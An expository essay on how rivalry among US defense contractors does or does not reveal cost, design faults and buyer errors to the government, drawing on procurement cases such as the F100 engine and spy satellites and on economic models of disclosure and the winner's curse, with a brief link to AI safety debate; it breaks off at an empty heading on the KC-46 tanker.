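# Competition Between Rival Contractors as a Source of Information for the Buyer

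## What the buyer knows and what the contractors know

Governments buy fighters, missiles, warships and spacecraft from private firms, which usually know more about these products than the government does. The standard remedy is to make the firms compete. The usual argument for competition concerns price, but competition may also inform the buyer, the government agency that pays for the work and must judge it. A second bid, a second prototype or a complaint from a losing bidder can reveal something that a lone supplier would have withheld or never investigated. American defense procurement offers several decades of evidence on how well this works. The evidence also bears on debate, a proposal from AI safety research in which two capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The judge is in something like the position of a procurement office facing two contractors.

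In the late 1970s, the US Air Force had only one contractor to hear from about the engine in its two newest fighters. The twin-engine F-15 and the single-engine F-16 both flew on the F100, a jet engine built by Pratt & Whitney. The F100 produced about eight pounds of thrust for every pound of its own weight, the highest ratio of any military aircraft engine, according to the trade article *Goodbye Stagnation* (1979). But soon after it entered service in 1974, it proved to have a very short working life and was prone to a "stall stagnation" that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, according to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. A commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that an F-16 pilot who lit the afterburner below 250 knots and above 25,000 feet risked a stall that only a shutdown would clear, and the aircraft had no other engine.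 The same commentary describes F-15s parked at Langley Air Force Base with their engines missing.

Pratt & Whitney knew the most about what was wrong with its F100 engine, how long a repair would take, and what it should cost, but it also stood to be paid for the work. The Air Force could audit the company's proposals. *Pricing of F-100 Engines for the F-15 and F-16 Aircraft Programs* (March 1979), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that Pentagon staff had analyzed the proposals thoroughly, and it found no sign that the negotiated price was unfair. But such an analysis starts from the supplier's own proposals. It can show whether the price follows from the supplier's account of the work much better than it can show whether another firm would have done the work differently or for less. The Air Force eventually paid General Electric to develop a rival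 engine.

### The stages of a weapons purchase

*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Pentagon, describes how the military acquires most large weapons. Officials first set a requirement, which is the capability they need, and determine whether the technology for it exists. If it doesn't, someone has to develop it before firms can design a weapon around it. For example, engineers had to work out the principles of stealth in the laboratory and test them in the field before any firm could offer a stealth aircraft. Once the technology exists, the agency issues a request for proposals, which sets out the requirement and the criteria for judging offers. Firms submit proposals and prices, and the agency compares them in a source selection, the formal process for choosing a winner.

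The winner receives a contract for full development, officially "engineering and manufacturing development." The firm turns a concept into a detailed design, prepares the tooling and sometimes the factory, and builds units close enough to the production model for the military to test. Production follows in yearly lots, each normally under its own fixed-price contract, for as long as twenty years. The Pentagon has renamed the phases several times. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) lists them as technical maturation and risk reduction, then engineering and manufacturing development, then production and deployment.

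Competition normally stops when the buyer awards the contract for full development. Two firms, occasionally more, compete for that contract, and the winner then sells the production lots as a sole source, meaning that the buyer asks no other firm for an offer. This limits what the buyer can learn from competition, because the firms compete while the product is still a proposal or at best a prototype, and the loser has left by the time the buyer wants to know why the hundredth aircraft costs what it does.

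There are exceptions. In second sourcing, the buyer brings in another producer and has the two firms compete for the yearly lots. Competition can also come from a different weapon that does a similar job, though Dominy and colleagues found very few formal contests of this sort. Usually the pressure is implicit and comes through the budget. If one system grows too expensive, the service buys fewer of it and more of the other. The government buys so few satellites that one contract generally covers both development and construction. In a small number of satellite cases, Dominy and colleagues found that bidders tended to promise radical innovations and optimistic schedules that proved unachievable. Competition in those programs left the buyer with a worse picture of what was possible.

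The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 nevertheless requires agencies, with listed exceptions, to seek "full and open competition," in which every responsible firm may submit a bid or proposal. The Act also ended the legal preference for sealed bidding, where the lowest qualified bid wins, which freed agencies to negotiate and weigh quality against price. Its provisions on protests by losing bidders and on second producers gave two other kinds of rivalry a legal basis.

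A purchase can satisfy the Act with only one realistic bidder, so Dominy and colleagues use "competition" only for a contest between at least two capable firms that want to win. Such firms have become scarce. The number of American companies able to build fixed-wing combat aircraft fell from eleven in 1960 to three by the late 1990s.

The effects of the main contest are also surprisingly hard to establish. The law is based on the presumption that competition holds down the cost of full development, but Dominy and colleagues found virtually no direct evidence for this. Almost all full-development contracts for major weapons are awarded by competition, so there are few others to compare them with. Costs also tend to grow so much after the award, partly because the buyer changes the program, that the original price is difficult to isolate. Dominy and colleagues think there is better evidence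 that competition drives innovation and makes contractors more responsive.

### Who knows what

Contractors typically know more about the relevant technologies, the main design options and the problems of manufacture. The Pentagon knows more about the threats the country faces, the capabilities it wants, and how much speed or range it would give up for a lower price or an earlier delivery. Dominy and colleagues divide the knowledge in roughly this way, and add that neither side can foresee some things, such as a new threat, a technical problem or a jump in the price of materials. Competition cannot give the buyer this information, because the contractors do not have it.

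The buyer's knowledge is easy to overlook because sellers in ordinary markets can find out most of it themselves. A carmaker surveys its customers and decides what to build. A weapons maker has a single customer, whose wishes depend partly on intelligence about foreign armies, and must wait for that customer to state a requirement. The stated requirement is fairly coarse. Under the current acquisition rules, in the Department of Energy's *Part 15* (2026), a request for proposals must list every factor that will affect the award, give the relative importance of each, and state whether the factors other than price, taken together, count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The firms design their proposals around those statements. If the buyer has misjudged its own needs, all the proposals are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them will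 not expose the mistake.

The buyer also has technical expertise. *Postscript II* (Edwards 2024) describes the selection of the TFX, a fighter for the Air Force and the Navy. Proposals arrived in December 1961, and between 100 and 200 specialists, at times more, from the Air Force, the Navy and NASA spent about six weeks evaluating them, in teams for operations, technical matters, logistics and management. Their report then went through a selection board, three commands and the service chiefs to the Secretary of Defense, who made the final decision. That decision was still extremely controversial, and the Senate's hearings on it fill ten volumes. Although the buyer had many experts, they were examining drawings and predictions that the contractors had prepared in order to win.

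The gap in knowledge would do little harm if both sides wanted the same thing, but a contractor's managers answer to shareholders, while the buyer wants performance, low cost and punctual delivery. Dominy and colleagues do not think these interests diverge radically, since a firm that hopes for further contracts has a reputation to protect, but the interests differ enough to affect what information a firm volunteers.

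Under a fixed-price contract, a firm that finds a cheaper way to build a weapon keeps the saving until the negotiated price falls to reflect the lower cost, which typically takes one to two years. The buyer eventually learns the lower cost, but pays for that information through the profit the firm makes in the meantime. Without that profit, the firm would have had less reason to look for the saving.

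### Four gaps in the buyer's knowledge

A buyer may know less than its contractors about the true cost of the work, the faults of a design, what a supplier could do if pressed, or the flaws in the buyer's own requirement and evaluation. A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. The Air Force of the late 1970s had at least the first three.

Competing bids give the buyer information about cost, because each bidder knows the trade and risks losing the contract if it pads its price. But firms bidding for full development are pricing something nobody has yet built, so an honest firm can be badly mistaken and a less honest one can bid low on purpose. A second producer gives better evidence, because two firms are then making the same article, or a close substitute, and pricing it from experience. That evidence comes late, however, and the buyer has to pay to set up the second producer.

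Bids reveal much less about the faults of a design. A price proposal was unlikely to reveal the F100's stall, and a firm may sincerely believe in an engine that has a serious defect. Building and testing a design exposes its faults, which is why buyers pay for prototypes before choosing. This information comes from the test rather than the rivalry, since a single prototype can fail just as plainly as one of a pair. A competing prototype lets the buyer judge whether a shortcoming is specific to one firm's design or a limit of the state of the art. It also gives each firm a reason to find its own faults before its rival profits from them.

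An audit can't show what a supplier could do under pressure, because nobody has recorded it. A sole supplier may report that a repair will take three years and quite possibly believe it, having never had to try for two. The buyer finds out by having an alternative, such as a second producer, parallel awards to two firms for the same job, or sometimes a substitute already on the market. For the C-17, a military transport aircraft, Dominy and colleagues trace the pressure on the contractor to an alternative that needed no development. They count the program among those that support their view that such pressure makes a contractor more responsive. The evidence is indirect and comes from a handful of programs.

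The buyer's own errors are hard to correct because the buyer is in charge. Some can be corrected before the contest starts. The rules in the Department of Energy's text let agencies circulate a draft request and discuss it with industry, so a firm can point out an impossible or needlessly expensive requirement if it is willing to annoy a customer. Once the buyer has chosen, a losing bidder can file a bid protest, a formal complaint that the buyer broke the rules or departed from its stated criteria. A protest can more readily correct a mistake in evaluation than a requirement that was unwise from the start. Competition between contractors is probably worse at revealing flaws in the buyer's requirement than anything else the buyer may not know.

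### Sealed proposals

In American source selection, rival contractors do not normally critique each other's designs in front of the buyer, because neither firm sees the other's proposal. Section *15.306 Exchanges with offerors after receipt of proposals* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for purchases, prohibits officials from revealing a bidder's technical solution to another bidder. This includes unique technology, inventive uses of commercial products, and anything that would compromise the bidder's intellectual property. Officials also may not disclose a bidder's price without its permission.

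The government is rewriting this part of the regulation. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use a shorter replacement since March 16, 2026. On September 18, the government formally proposed making the new text permanent, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, but there is no date yet for a final rule. The version agencies already use keeps the ban on revealing a rival's solution.

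The secrecy dates back at least to the Air Corps Act of 1926, which Edwards (2026) regards as the origin of the modern system. The Act required aircraft designers to submit their designs and prices under seal. It also required the government to announce how each design had scored on each feature, so that the losers could challenge the result. *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* collects the names that the 1984 edition of the regulation gave to the forbidden practices. "Technical transfusion" meant disclosing one firm's technical information in a way that improved a competitor's proposal. "Technical leveling" meant coaching a weak proposal, over successive rounds, up to the standard of the others. "Auction techniques" included telling a firm what price it had to meet or where it stood against its rivals. The regulation dropped these terms in 1997 but kept the core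 of the prohibition.

Officials have good reason to keep one firm's ideas from another. A firm that expected them to give its best idea to a competitor would leave the idea out of its proposal, and the buyer would know less. But this protection also means that the engineers best qualified to find a flaw in a design, those who have just spent months on the same problem at another company, never see it. The buyer has to criticize the designs itself. Its officials must tell each firm still in the running about the deficiencies and significant weaknesses they have found in that firm's own proposal, and the firm may then revise it. Even in these exchanges, officials have often told firms little. Edwards describes contracting officers who, wary of protests, told bidders what was wrong with their proposals, occasionally by reading aloud from a memorandum, but declined to say how to fix it.

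In a procurement competition, therefore, each firm mostly makes the best case it can for its own product, and the buyer compares the cases. A firm can try to steer the evaluators toward its rival's weak points, but it has to guess what they are. Limited information from one proposal does sometimes reach the other bidders through the buyer. If a firm offers something that departs from the stated requirement and the buyer likes the idea, the text published by the Department of Energy says that the contracting officer must amend the requirement for every firm still in the contest. The amendment should not reveal the solution that prompted it, so the other firms learn that the buyer has changed its mind but have to work out for themselves what might have changed it.

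How much further an official may go is unsettled. The new rules use the word "negotiation" where the old ones used "discussions", and their drafters have said that they want real bargaining. Edwards asks whether a contracting officer could now invite one firm to offer a specific improvement that the officer saw in a competitor's proposal, at a lower price than the competitor's. The rules are unclear on this, so the tribunals that hear bid protests will probably have to decide.

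## Why rivals may disclose what a single seller withholds

A firm preparing a sealed proposal chooses which of its test results to include. It can easily leave out bad results, but inventing results is risky because the buyer may ask for the records or repeat the test. Economists call evidence verifiable if its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. Since the early 1980s, they have worked out when a buyer who depends on such evidence will still learn the truth.

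### One seller

Suppose a firm has tested an engine and has a score from 0 to 10. The buyer knows about the test, and the firm can show the score or withhold it. A firm with a 10 will show it. A buyer who sees no score can then infer that it is 9 or lower, so a firm with a 9 does better to show its score than to let the buyer guess. The same reasoning applies to a firm with an 8, and so on down the scale, until only a firm with a 0 has nothing to gain by showing its score. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is the usual source for this argument.

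All of this depends on the buyer being sceptical. A naive buyer, who assumes that a missing score is an ordinary 5, will mistake any firm that withholds a lower score for an average one. Scepticism also requires knowledge, since an officer who had never heard of a stall stagnation would not notice that an engine brochure omitted it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a buyer may get all the relevant information without competition, but only if the buyer is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the seller's preferences.

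Even a sophisticated buyer cannot be sure why a seller is silent if the seller might really have nothing to show. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result stays silent and looks the same to the buyer as one with an inconclusive result. Suppose half of all engines are good, worth 10 to the buyer, half are worthless, and one test in five is inconclusive. All the sellers with worthless engines then stay silent, as do a fifth of those with good ones. A buyer who reasons correctly will value a silent seller's engine at about 1.7, which is too much for a worthless engine and far too little for a good one.

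In *Persuasion and Pricing*, Eso and Wallace (2012) model bargaining between a seller and a buyer who can each find and hide hard evidence about a product's value. The seller may hold out for a high price for some time before settling for less. During this delay, a buyer with no evidence becomes increasingly convinced that the seller is hiding bad news.

### Two sellers with opposed interests

Rivalry can do the work of scepticism. In the case that Milgrom and Roberts identify, even a naive buyer makes the choice that a fully informed buyer would make. The argument needs four conditions:

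- For every wrong choice the buyer might make, at least one firm would strictly prefer the right one.
- That firm knows all the relevant facts, including those about its rival, and can prove them.
- Proving them costs the firm nothing, or at least less than it would gain.
- A buyer who sees the full proof understands it and acts on it.

To prove this, suppose the buyer is about to choose wrongly. Some firm would prefer the right choice and could bring it about by publishing the evidence. A firm that follows its own interests would already have published it, so the wrong choice cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course. The buyer does not have to interpret anyone's silence or know what either firm wants. When the buyer must pick one of two firms and both want the contract, one of them always prefers the right choice, because a mistake would lose it the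 sale.

Suppose two rival firms each offer an engine, and each engine has a score out of 10 for endurance and another for resistance to stalls. The buyer values an engine at the sum of its scores and naively assumes that any missing score is a 5. Both firms attended all the tests and have the records for both engines.

| | Endurance | Stall resistance | True total | Buyer's estimate if each firm shows only its own better score |
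|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| Engine B | 4 | 9 | 13 | 14 |

If each firm shows only its own better score, the buyer picks engine A, which is the worse engine. Firm B can prevent this by publishing engine A's stall score, which lowers the buyer's estimate of A to 12. Firm A can retaliate by publishing engine B's endurance score, but that only lowers the estimate of B to 13, and B still wins, so Firm A may not bother. The buyer would then choose the right engine but believe it is worth 14, and might well overpay. The firms' opposed interests guarantee the right choice here, but not that the buyer learns everything.

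A naive buyer would struggle to understand a complete set of engine test data, and formal work on debate between AI systems tries to relax the requirement that the buyer understand it all. The other conditions also often fail in procurement. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally sufficient when the buyer is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

### When rivalry fails to bring out the facts

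Suppose each firm knows only its own engine's scores. Firm B can no longer reveal engine A's stalls, and nothing it can show about its own engine will raise the buyer's estimate of that engine above 14, so engine A wins with 15. A sceptical buyer who treated missing scores as zeros would still choose correctly, because each firm would then have to publish its own weak score to avoid being given a zero. In that case, the firms would disclose because of the buyer's scepticism rather than their rivalry.

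This is close to the normal situation in American source selection, where officials may not show one firm's technical solution to another. A rival can still help the buyer a little. Firm B can advertise its own stall score, which reminds the buyer that stalls matter and that firm A has not mentioned them. It can also urge the buyer to run the same stall test on both engines, which requires no access to A's records.

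Rivals may also share a fault. If both engines use an alloy that cracks in salt air, the right decision is to buy neither. But suppose each firm has an even chance of winning a contract that would bring it $200 million in profit. Silence is then worth an average of $100 million to each firm, while disclosure would end the program and earn them nothing, so neither wants the buyer to reject both engines. The maker of an older engine without the alloy would want that, and would have a strong reason to point out the fault. The satellite bidders who promised schedules they could not meet may have been in a similar position to the two engine firms, since none of them stood to gain by telling the buyer that every proposed schedule was too short.

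Producing evidence usually costs money, and a firm weighs that cost against its own gain rather than the buyer's. If a $5 million test would raise a firm's chance of winning $100 million from 40 to 43 percent, the firm will not run it, even if the result would save the buyer far more. Adding rivals can make this worse. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, and under some conditions the decision maker is worse off with more informants. When concealing or falsifying evidence is costly instead, disclosure by one party encourages disclosure by the others.

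Some claims, such as what production will cost in the next decade, can't be verified when the buyer has to choose, because there is no record to check as there is for past tests. If firm A could win by saying that engine B will be expensive to maintain, it would say so whether or not it was true, so a buyer who understood this would ignore the claim. Firms can also be sincerely wrong about the future, which causes the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bid to come from the firm that most underestimated the cost.

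A different problem arises when the buyer already has a firm opinion. Cummins and Nyman (2002), in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, show that competition can make firms reluctant to act on private information that their customers dislike, even when everyone is rational. A contractor who knows that a required top speed is a waste of money may offer it anyway, for fear that the rival will, and the buyer's mistake then goes uncorrected.

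### Advocates and neutral investigators

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows that a neutral expert hired to look for evidence on both sides can be hard to motivate. In its model, the employer cannot observe effort and can tie pay only to the final decision. The expert may find evidence for either of two causes. Evidence for one cause alone changes the decision, but evidence for both cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged. An expert who earns a bonus for changing the decision therefore has a motive to hide the second piece of evidence, since reporting it would lose the bonus.

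Suppose each search costs $1 million and succeeds 40 percent of the time. A neutral investigator who searches for one cause has a 40 percent chance of a bonus. Searching for both raises that chance only to 48 percent, because the bonus depends on finding evidence for exactly one cause. The bonus must therefore be at least $12.5 million to make the second search worthwhile, and the employer pays $6 million on average for $2 million of work. If the employer instead hires two advocates, each searches for one cause and earns a bonus if the decision goes that way. Each wins 24 percent of the time, so a bonus of about $4.2 million is enough, and the employer pays $2 million on average. If searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus of this kind will get the neutral investigator to search for both causes.

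The result depends heavily on the assumption about pay. An employer who could pay for the evidence itself would have less trouble with a neutral investigator. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows such contracts and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. In weapons buying, the contractors are already partisans because their reward depends on the buyer's decision.

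Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone, and proves that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if neither party proves anything.

In a simplified example, an engine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Its maker has conclusive evidence 90 percent of the time and the rival 30 percent of the time, while a neutral investigator would find it 60 percent of the time, the average of the two. The investigator has to guess in the other 40 percent of cases and gets half of those wrong, so it errs in 20 percent of all cases. A buyer who hears both firms can rule against the maker whenever neither produces proof, because the maker of a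 safe engine would probably have had some. The buyer then errs only when the engine is safe and the maker lacks evidence, which is 5 percent of the time.

But the buyer has to know which firm is better informed. Putting the burden of proof on the rival would raise the error rate to 35 percent, well above the neutral investigator's. If both firms had evidence 60 percent of the time, the two procedures would have the same error rate in this example.

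Other models are less favorable to advocates. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a judge who relies on the difference between each party's most favorable piece of evidence with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. They find that neither procedure is always better. The extremes are quite informative if test results are spread evenly between fixed limits, but if most results cluster together with a few outliers, two advocates will show the buyer the outliers.

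### Paying each firm by its rival's costs

Rivalry can also inform the buyer without any firm disclosing anything about a competitor. An efficient sole supplier can ask for roughly the price an inefficient one would need, because the buyer cannot tell the two apart. Dominy and colleagues point out that a competing firm knows no more than the buyer about its rival's efficiency, so it has to bid below the price it would ask as a sole supplier.

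Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, goes further and takes the firm's own costs out of its price altogether. With *N* identical firms, the buyer pays firm *i* a unit price *p* and a lump sum *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here *c* is a firm's unit cost and *R* is what it spent to reduce that cost. The price is the average of the other firms' unit costs, and the lump sum is the average of their spending on cost reduction.

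With two firms, the buyer pays each one its rival's cost per engine, plus a lump sum equal to the rival's spending on tooling. Suppose both build 100 engines at $3 million each, and either could cut this to $2.7 million by spending $20 million on new tooling. If only firm A invests, it still receives $3 million an engine, so it saves $30 million on production and comes out $10 million ahead. Firm B receives $2.7 million for engines that cost it $3 million, and loses $10 million even after a lump sum of $20 million. If both invest, both break even and the buyer pays less overall. Investing leaves a firm $10 million better off whatever its rival does, which equals the investment's net saving to society, and the buyer never has to estimate what an engine ought to cost.

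The scheme requires comparable firms. Shleifer extends it to firms with observable differences and notes that Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly, pays hospitals in a very similar way, by diagnosis. Two fighter engines with different designs are harder to compare, since a higher cost may reflect a better engine. Firms can defeat the scheme by colluding, because each firm's inflated costs raise the price the other is paid. The buyer must also be willing to let an inefficient firm lose money, and Dominy and colleagues note that the government may step in to save a large defense contractor from bankruptcy.

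### Production profits as prizes

Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argues that defense procurement needs to leave some excess profit, which yardstick pricing is designed to eliminate. The buyer wants firms to put their best ideas into a design competition, but it can't easily write a contract that pays for the quality of an idea. Instead, the winner's prize is a higher than normal profit on the production contracts that follow.

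The prize is largely the savings a firm keeps until the negotiated price catches up with its costs. Dominy and colleagues illustrate the delay with the F-22 fighter. The Air Force ordered the fifth production lot in 2004 and the sixth in 2005, but a fighter takes two to three years to build, so nobody knew the actual cost of the fifth lot until about 2007 or 2008. Any saving Lockheed Martin made on the fifth lot could lower the price of the seventh or eighth lot at the earliest, so the firm could benefit without misstating its costs.

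Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large. Firms also behave as if the prizes are large. Seven teams reportedly spent about $100 million each of their own money on proposals for the fighter that became the F-22. In 2005 the electronics firm Harris was on the losing side of a contest for a military radio, but it kept developing its own version without a contract. The Army and Marines bought large numbers of this radio, the Falcon III, which did less than the planned one but was available. The prize led a losing firm to show the buyer an alternative that the official program had not offered. But a large prize also gives every firm a stronger reason to hide its own faults. Share prices reflect what investors expected to earn, so they cannot be used to judge whether the proposals were candid.

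Prizes can spare the buyer from supervising research, at least in a laboratory. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, had 103 students compete in research tournaments. In each round, a student could pay for random draws between 0 and 999, and the highest number in the group won a fixed prize. The theory predicted that contestants would stop once they had drawn a good enough number, and most did. Total effort and the winning numbers came close to the predictions, although contestants tended to spend too much in long tournaments with many competitors. A weapons buyer can't rank two designs as easily as the sponsor of these tournaments could rank numbers, and a prize that goes to the wrong design rewards firms for impressing the evaluators.

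Rogerson (1992), in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, observes that the official profit rules do not explicitly acknowledge that some of the profit is a reward for innovation. A buyer who sees only an overpriced production contract may therefore bring in a second producer to try to push the price down. Competition should reveal more about what the weapon costs to make, but it also divides the reward between two firms, and Dominy and colleagues warn that firms may then have less reason to innovate.

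## What competing bids reveal and what they hide

The only competing prices a buyer usually sees are firms' bids for full development. How much the buyer can learn from them depends on what the firms know.

Bids are most informative when each firm knows its own cost and costs differ from firm to firm. Suppose the design is settled, the lowest bid wins, and all anyone knows about a rival's cost is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere from $8 billion to $12 billion. With *N* bidders, a firm whose own cost is *c* billion dollars does best to bid

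$$b = c + \frac{12 - c}{N}$$

A firm with a cost of $9 billion therefore bids $10.5 billion against one rival and $9.75 billion against three. Firms with higher costs always bid higher, so the firm with the lowest cost wins, and a buyer who knows the formula can calculate each firm's cost from its bid.

When the Army held a contest in 2009 for a family of medium trucks, one Texas plant had already built more than 56,000 of the trucks and trailers, Dominy and colleagues report. The government supplied 60 percent of the basic vehicle's parts by value, so the Army was essentially looking for the cheapest assembler. BAE Systems had paid $4.5 billion in 2007 for the company that owned the plant, but Oshkosh, another truck maker, underbid BAE and won. The Army thus found a lower price than its existing supplier would offer, though Oshkosh had never made this truck and could have misjudged the cost.

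### When every firm is guessing at the same cost

When bidders compete to build a weapon that nobody has built before, they share much of the uncertainty about its cost, because whichever firm wins will have to write the same kind of software and pass the same tests. Suppose the job will cost *C* whichever firm does it, and each of *N* firms makes an honest estimate with an error equally likely to fall anywhere between −*a* and +*a*. The lowest estimate will then be below *C* on average, even though each firm's estimate is correct on average.

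The chance that one firm's error is greater than some value *x* is (*a* − *x*)/2*a*. The chance that all *N* errors are greater than *x* is that fraction raised to the power *N*. The average value of the lowest error is therefore

$$E[\min e_i] = -a + \int_{-a}^{a}\left(\frac{a-x}{2a}\right)^{N}dx = -a + \frac{2a}{N+1} = -a\,\frac{N-1}{N+1}$$

On average, *N* random points divide the range of possible errors into *N* + 1 equal gaps, and the lowest point sits one gap above the bottom. If the true cost is $10 billion and *a* is $2 billion, the lowest estimate averages $9.33 billion with two bidders and $8.8 billion with four. If firms simply bid their estimates, the winner loses money on average. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse as more firms enter.

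A careful firm corrects for the curse by asking what the job is likely to cost if its estimate is the lowest. It has to add *a*(*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) to its estimate to break even, and more to make a profit. How much more it can add depends on its rivals. If the firms know how large the errors can be but have no other information about the cost, each does best to add the full $2 billion, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a firm needs a larger correction but can add less for profit, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly.

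| Bidders | Lowest estimate, on average | Addition needed to break even | Winning price if every firm bids optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9.33 billion | $0.67 billion | $11.33 billion |
| 4 | $8.80 billion | $1.20 billion | $10.80 billion |
| 8 | $8.44 billion | $1.56 billion | $10.44 billion |

More bidders bring the winning price closer to the true cost if the firms correct properly, and push it further below the true cost if they don't correct at all. The buyer sees the price fall in both cases.

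In experiments, bidders mostly fail to correct for the winner's curse. In the early 1980s, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars that each held $8 in coins to business students. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. (When people bid to buy, the curse makes the winner pay too much.) John Kagel and Dan Levin later found that experienced bidders made money in groups of three or four but lost it in groups of six or seven. When Kagel, Levin and Douglas Dyer had construction executives bid for imaginary contracts whose cost was unknown but the same for every bidder, the executives lost money much as students did. A construction firm probably does better in its own trade, where it has past jobs to go by, but a firm bidding on a new kind of satellite has few similar jobs to draw on.

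When the winning bidder has underestimated the cost, the contract determines who pays for the error. *DoD Acquisition — To Compete or Not Compete* (Levenson, 2014) simulated a weapons program 1,000 times, comparing a sole source with the lower of two bidders whose estimates were equally inaccurate. Under a fixed-price contract, competition saved the buyer money on average, at the winner's expense, although it cost more than the sole source in about a third of the runs. Under a contract that reimburses costs, competition barely changed what the buyer finally paid. Overruns averaged close to zero for the sole source but were higher for the winner of a competition, because the winner had started from a lower estimate, not because it was less efficient. The buyer therefore paid about as much as it would have paid the sole source, but had planned to pay less.

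### Low bids made on purpose

A firm can also bid below a cost that it has estimated correctly. This is called a buy-in, and it makes sense if the firm expects to recover the loss once its rivals have gone. Suppose a company expects an aircraft to cost $5 billion to develop and offers to do it for $4 billion. If it wins, it will be the only firm able to build the aircraft. An extra $5 million of profit on each of 400 aircraft would bring in $2 billion, so the company would break even on average if production had a 50% chance of going ahead.

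The winner can also recover the money through changes to the contract. If the buyer decides during development that it wants a different radar, only the winner can install it, so the two sides negotiate the price without a competing offer. Dominy and colleagues list such changes among a contractor's opportunities for profit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long described buying-in as making an offer below expected cost in the hope of overpriced changes or follow-on contracts.

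The winner's curse and the buy-in produce the same low bid, but the firm's internal records would differ. A firm that bought in has an internal estimate above its bid, which an auditor might find, whereas a firm suffering from the curse believes its bid and has records that support it. Losses from the curse give a firm reason to correct its estimates, while a successful buy-in encourages it to bid low again. But a firm that expects the buyer to cover overruns has little reason to correct for the curse, so a mistaken low bid can serve the same purpose as a deliberate one.

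Thin profits can't explain a very low offer. According to Levenson, defense firms' margins ran between 5 and 10 percent from 1989 to 2006. In the simulation, competitors who cut their average margin from 10 percent to 7 saved the buyer 3.7 percent. An offer 20 percent below a rival's must come from a cheaper way of doing the work, an error or a planned loss, and the buyer can't tell which from the price alone.

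Even after the price rises, the buyer may not learn whether a low estimate was knowingly unrealistic. In the late 1990s, the Air Force had to justify its JASSM cruise missile against an existing Navy missile, and JASSM's low estimated price was an important advantage in the official comparisons. The average price then almost doubled. Dominy and colleagues suggest that pressure from the Navy missile may have contributed to the ambitious price goals, but the record does not show whether anyone knew the goals were out of reach.

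### Newcomers and the spy satellites

In practice, a firm that built the previous system knows the cost much better than a newcomer does, but the simple derivation gives every bidder the same range of error. Suppose the incumbent knows that the job costs $10 billion and bids that amount, while a newcomer bids its own estimate, which may be off by up to $2 billion either way. The newcomer wins only when its estimate is too low, and its winning bids are on average $1 billion below the true cost.

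American military satellites seem to have followed this pattern. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that recent follow-on contracts had mostly gone to firms other than the established producer, and that these newcomers had been more optimistic about complexity, risk and cost. Dominy and colleagues, who report the findings, cite a later study's explanation that incumbents must base their estimates on what their own satellites cost, while newcomers can choose which past programs to compare themselves with. In 1996 Lockheed Martin beat TRW, which had built the country's missile-warning satellites since the 1970s, for the contract to build their replacement. The first launch slipped from 2002 to 2011. Lockheed Martin also won a contest to replace a very successful Boeing communications satellite, and that first launch slipped from 2008 to the end of 2011.

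The same later study also credits newcomers with bolder designs and better managers, so the buyer may have been paying partly for real innovation. Dominy and colleagues blame the satellite bidders' unachievable plans on the form of contract as well as the competition. With no separate production contracts to win later and costs usually reimbursed, a firm gains more from proposing an innovative design than from making it work.

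In the most expensive of these contests, Lockheed Martin was the incumbent, having built the country's imaging spy satellites for four decades. The National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that buys them, chose Boeing to build the next generation, called Future Imagery Architecture. In *NRO Announces FIA Contract Winner* (1999), the agency promised a "more capable but less costly" system but kept the contract price classified. In a later account, *1999*, Aviation Week wrote that Boeing had offered twice the performance at half the cost. Analysts thought the work could be worth as much as $15 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Given Go-Ahead on Spy-Satellite Project*, and the Pentagon refused Lockheed Martin's request to halt the award.

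By 2005 the cost had risen far beyond the original figure of roughly $6 billion. In *Defense Cos. Battle Over Satellite Program*, Shrader (2005) reported that the program was at least $4 billion to $5 billion over budget and that it was widely agreed Boeing had promised too much. The government canceled the optical satellites that year, but Boeing kept the radar satellites, which eventually flew.

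Boeing may well have believed its own proposal. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract* thought the company had bid very aggressively without understanding the technology as well as Lockheed Martin did. Boeing had made rockets and communications satellites but had little experience with satellites that carry large optics. If the analyst is right, this looks more like the winner's curse than a buy-in, although outsiders cannot check a classified bid. The agency had some warning, because Lockheed Martin, its only experienced supplier, was asking much more for a less ambitious system. That difference could have meant either that Lockheed Martin was complacent or that Boeing was wrong.

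### The KC-46 tanker

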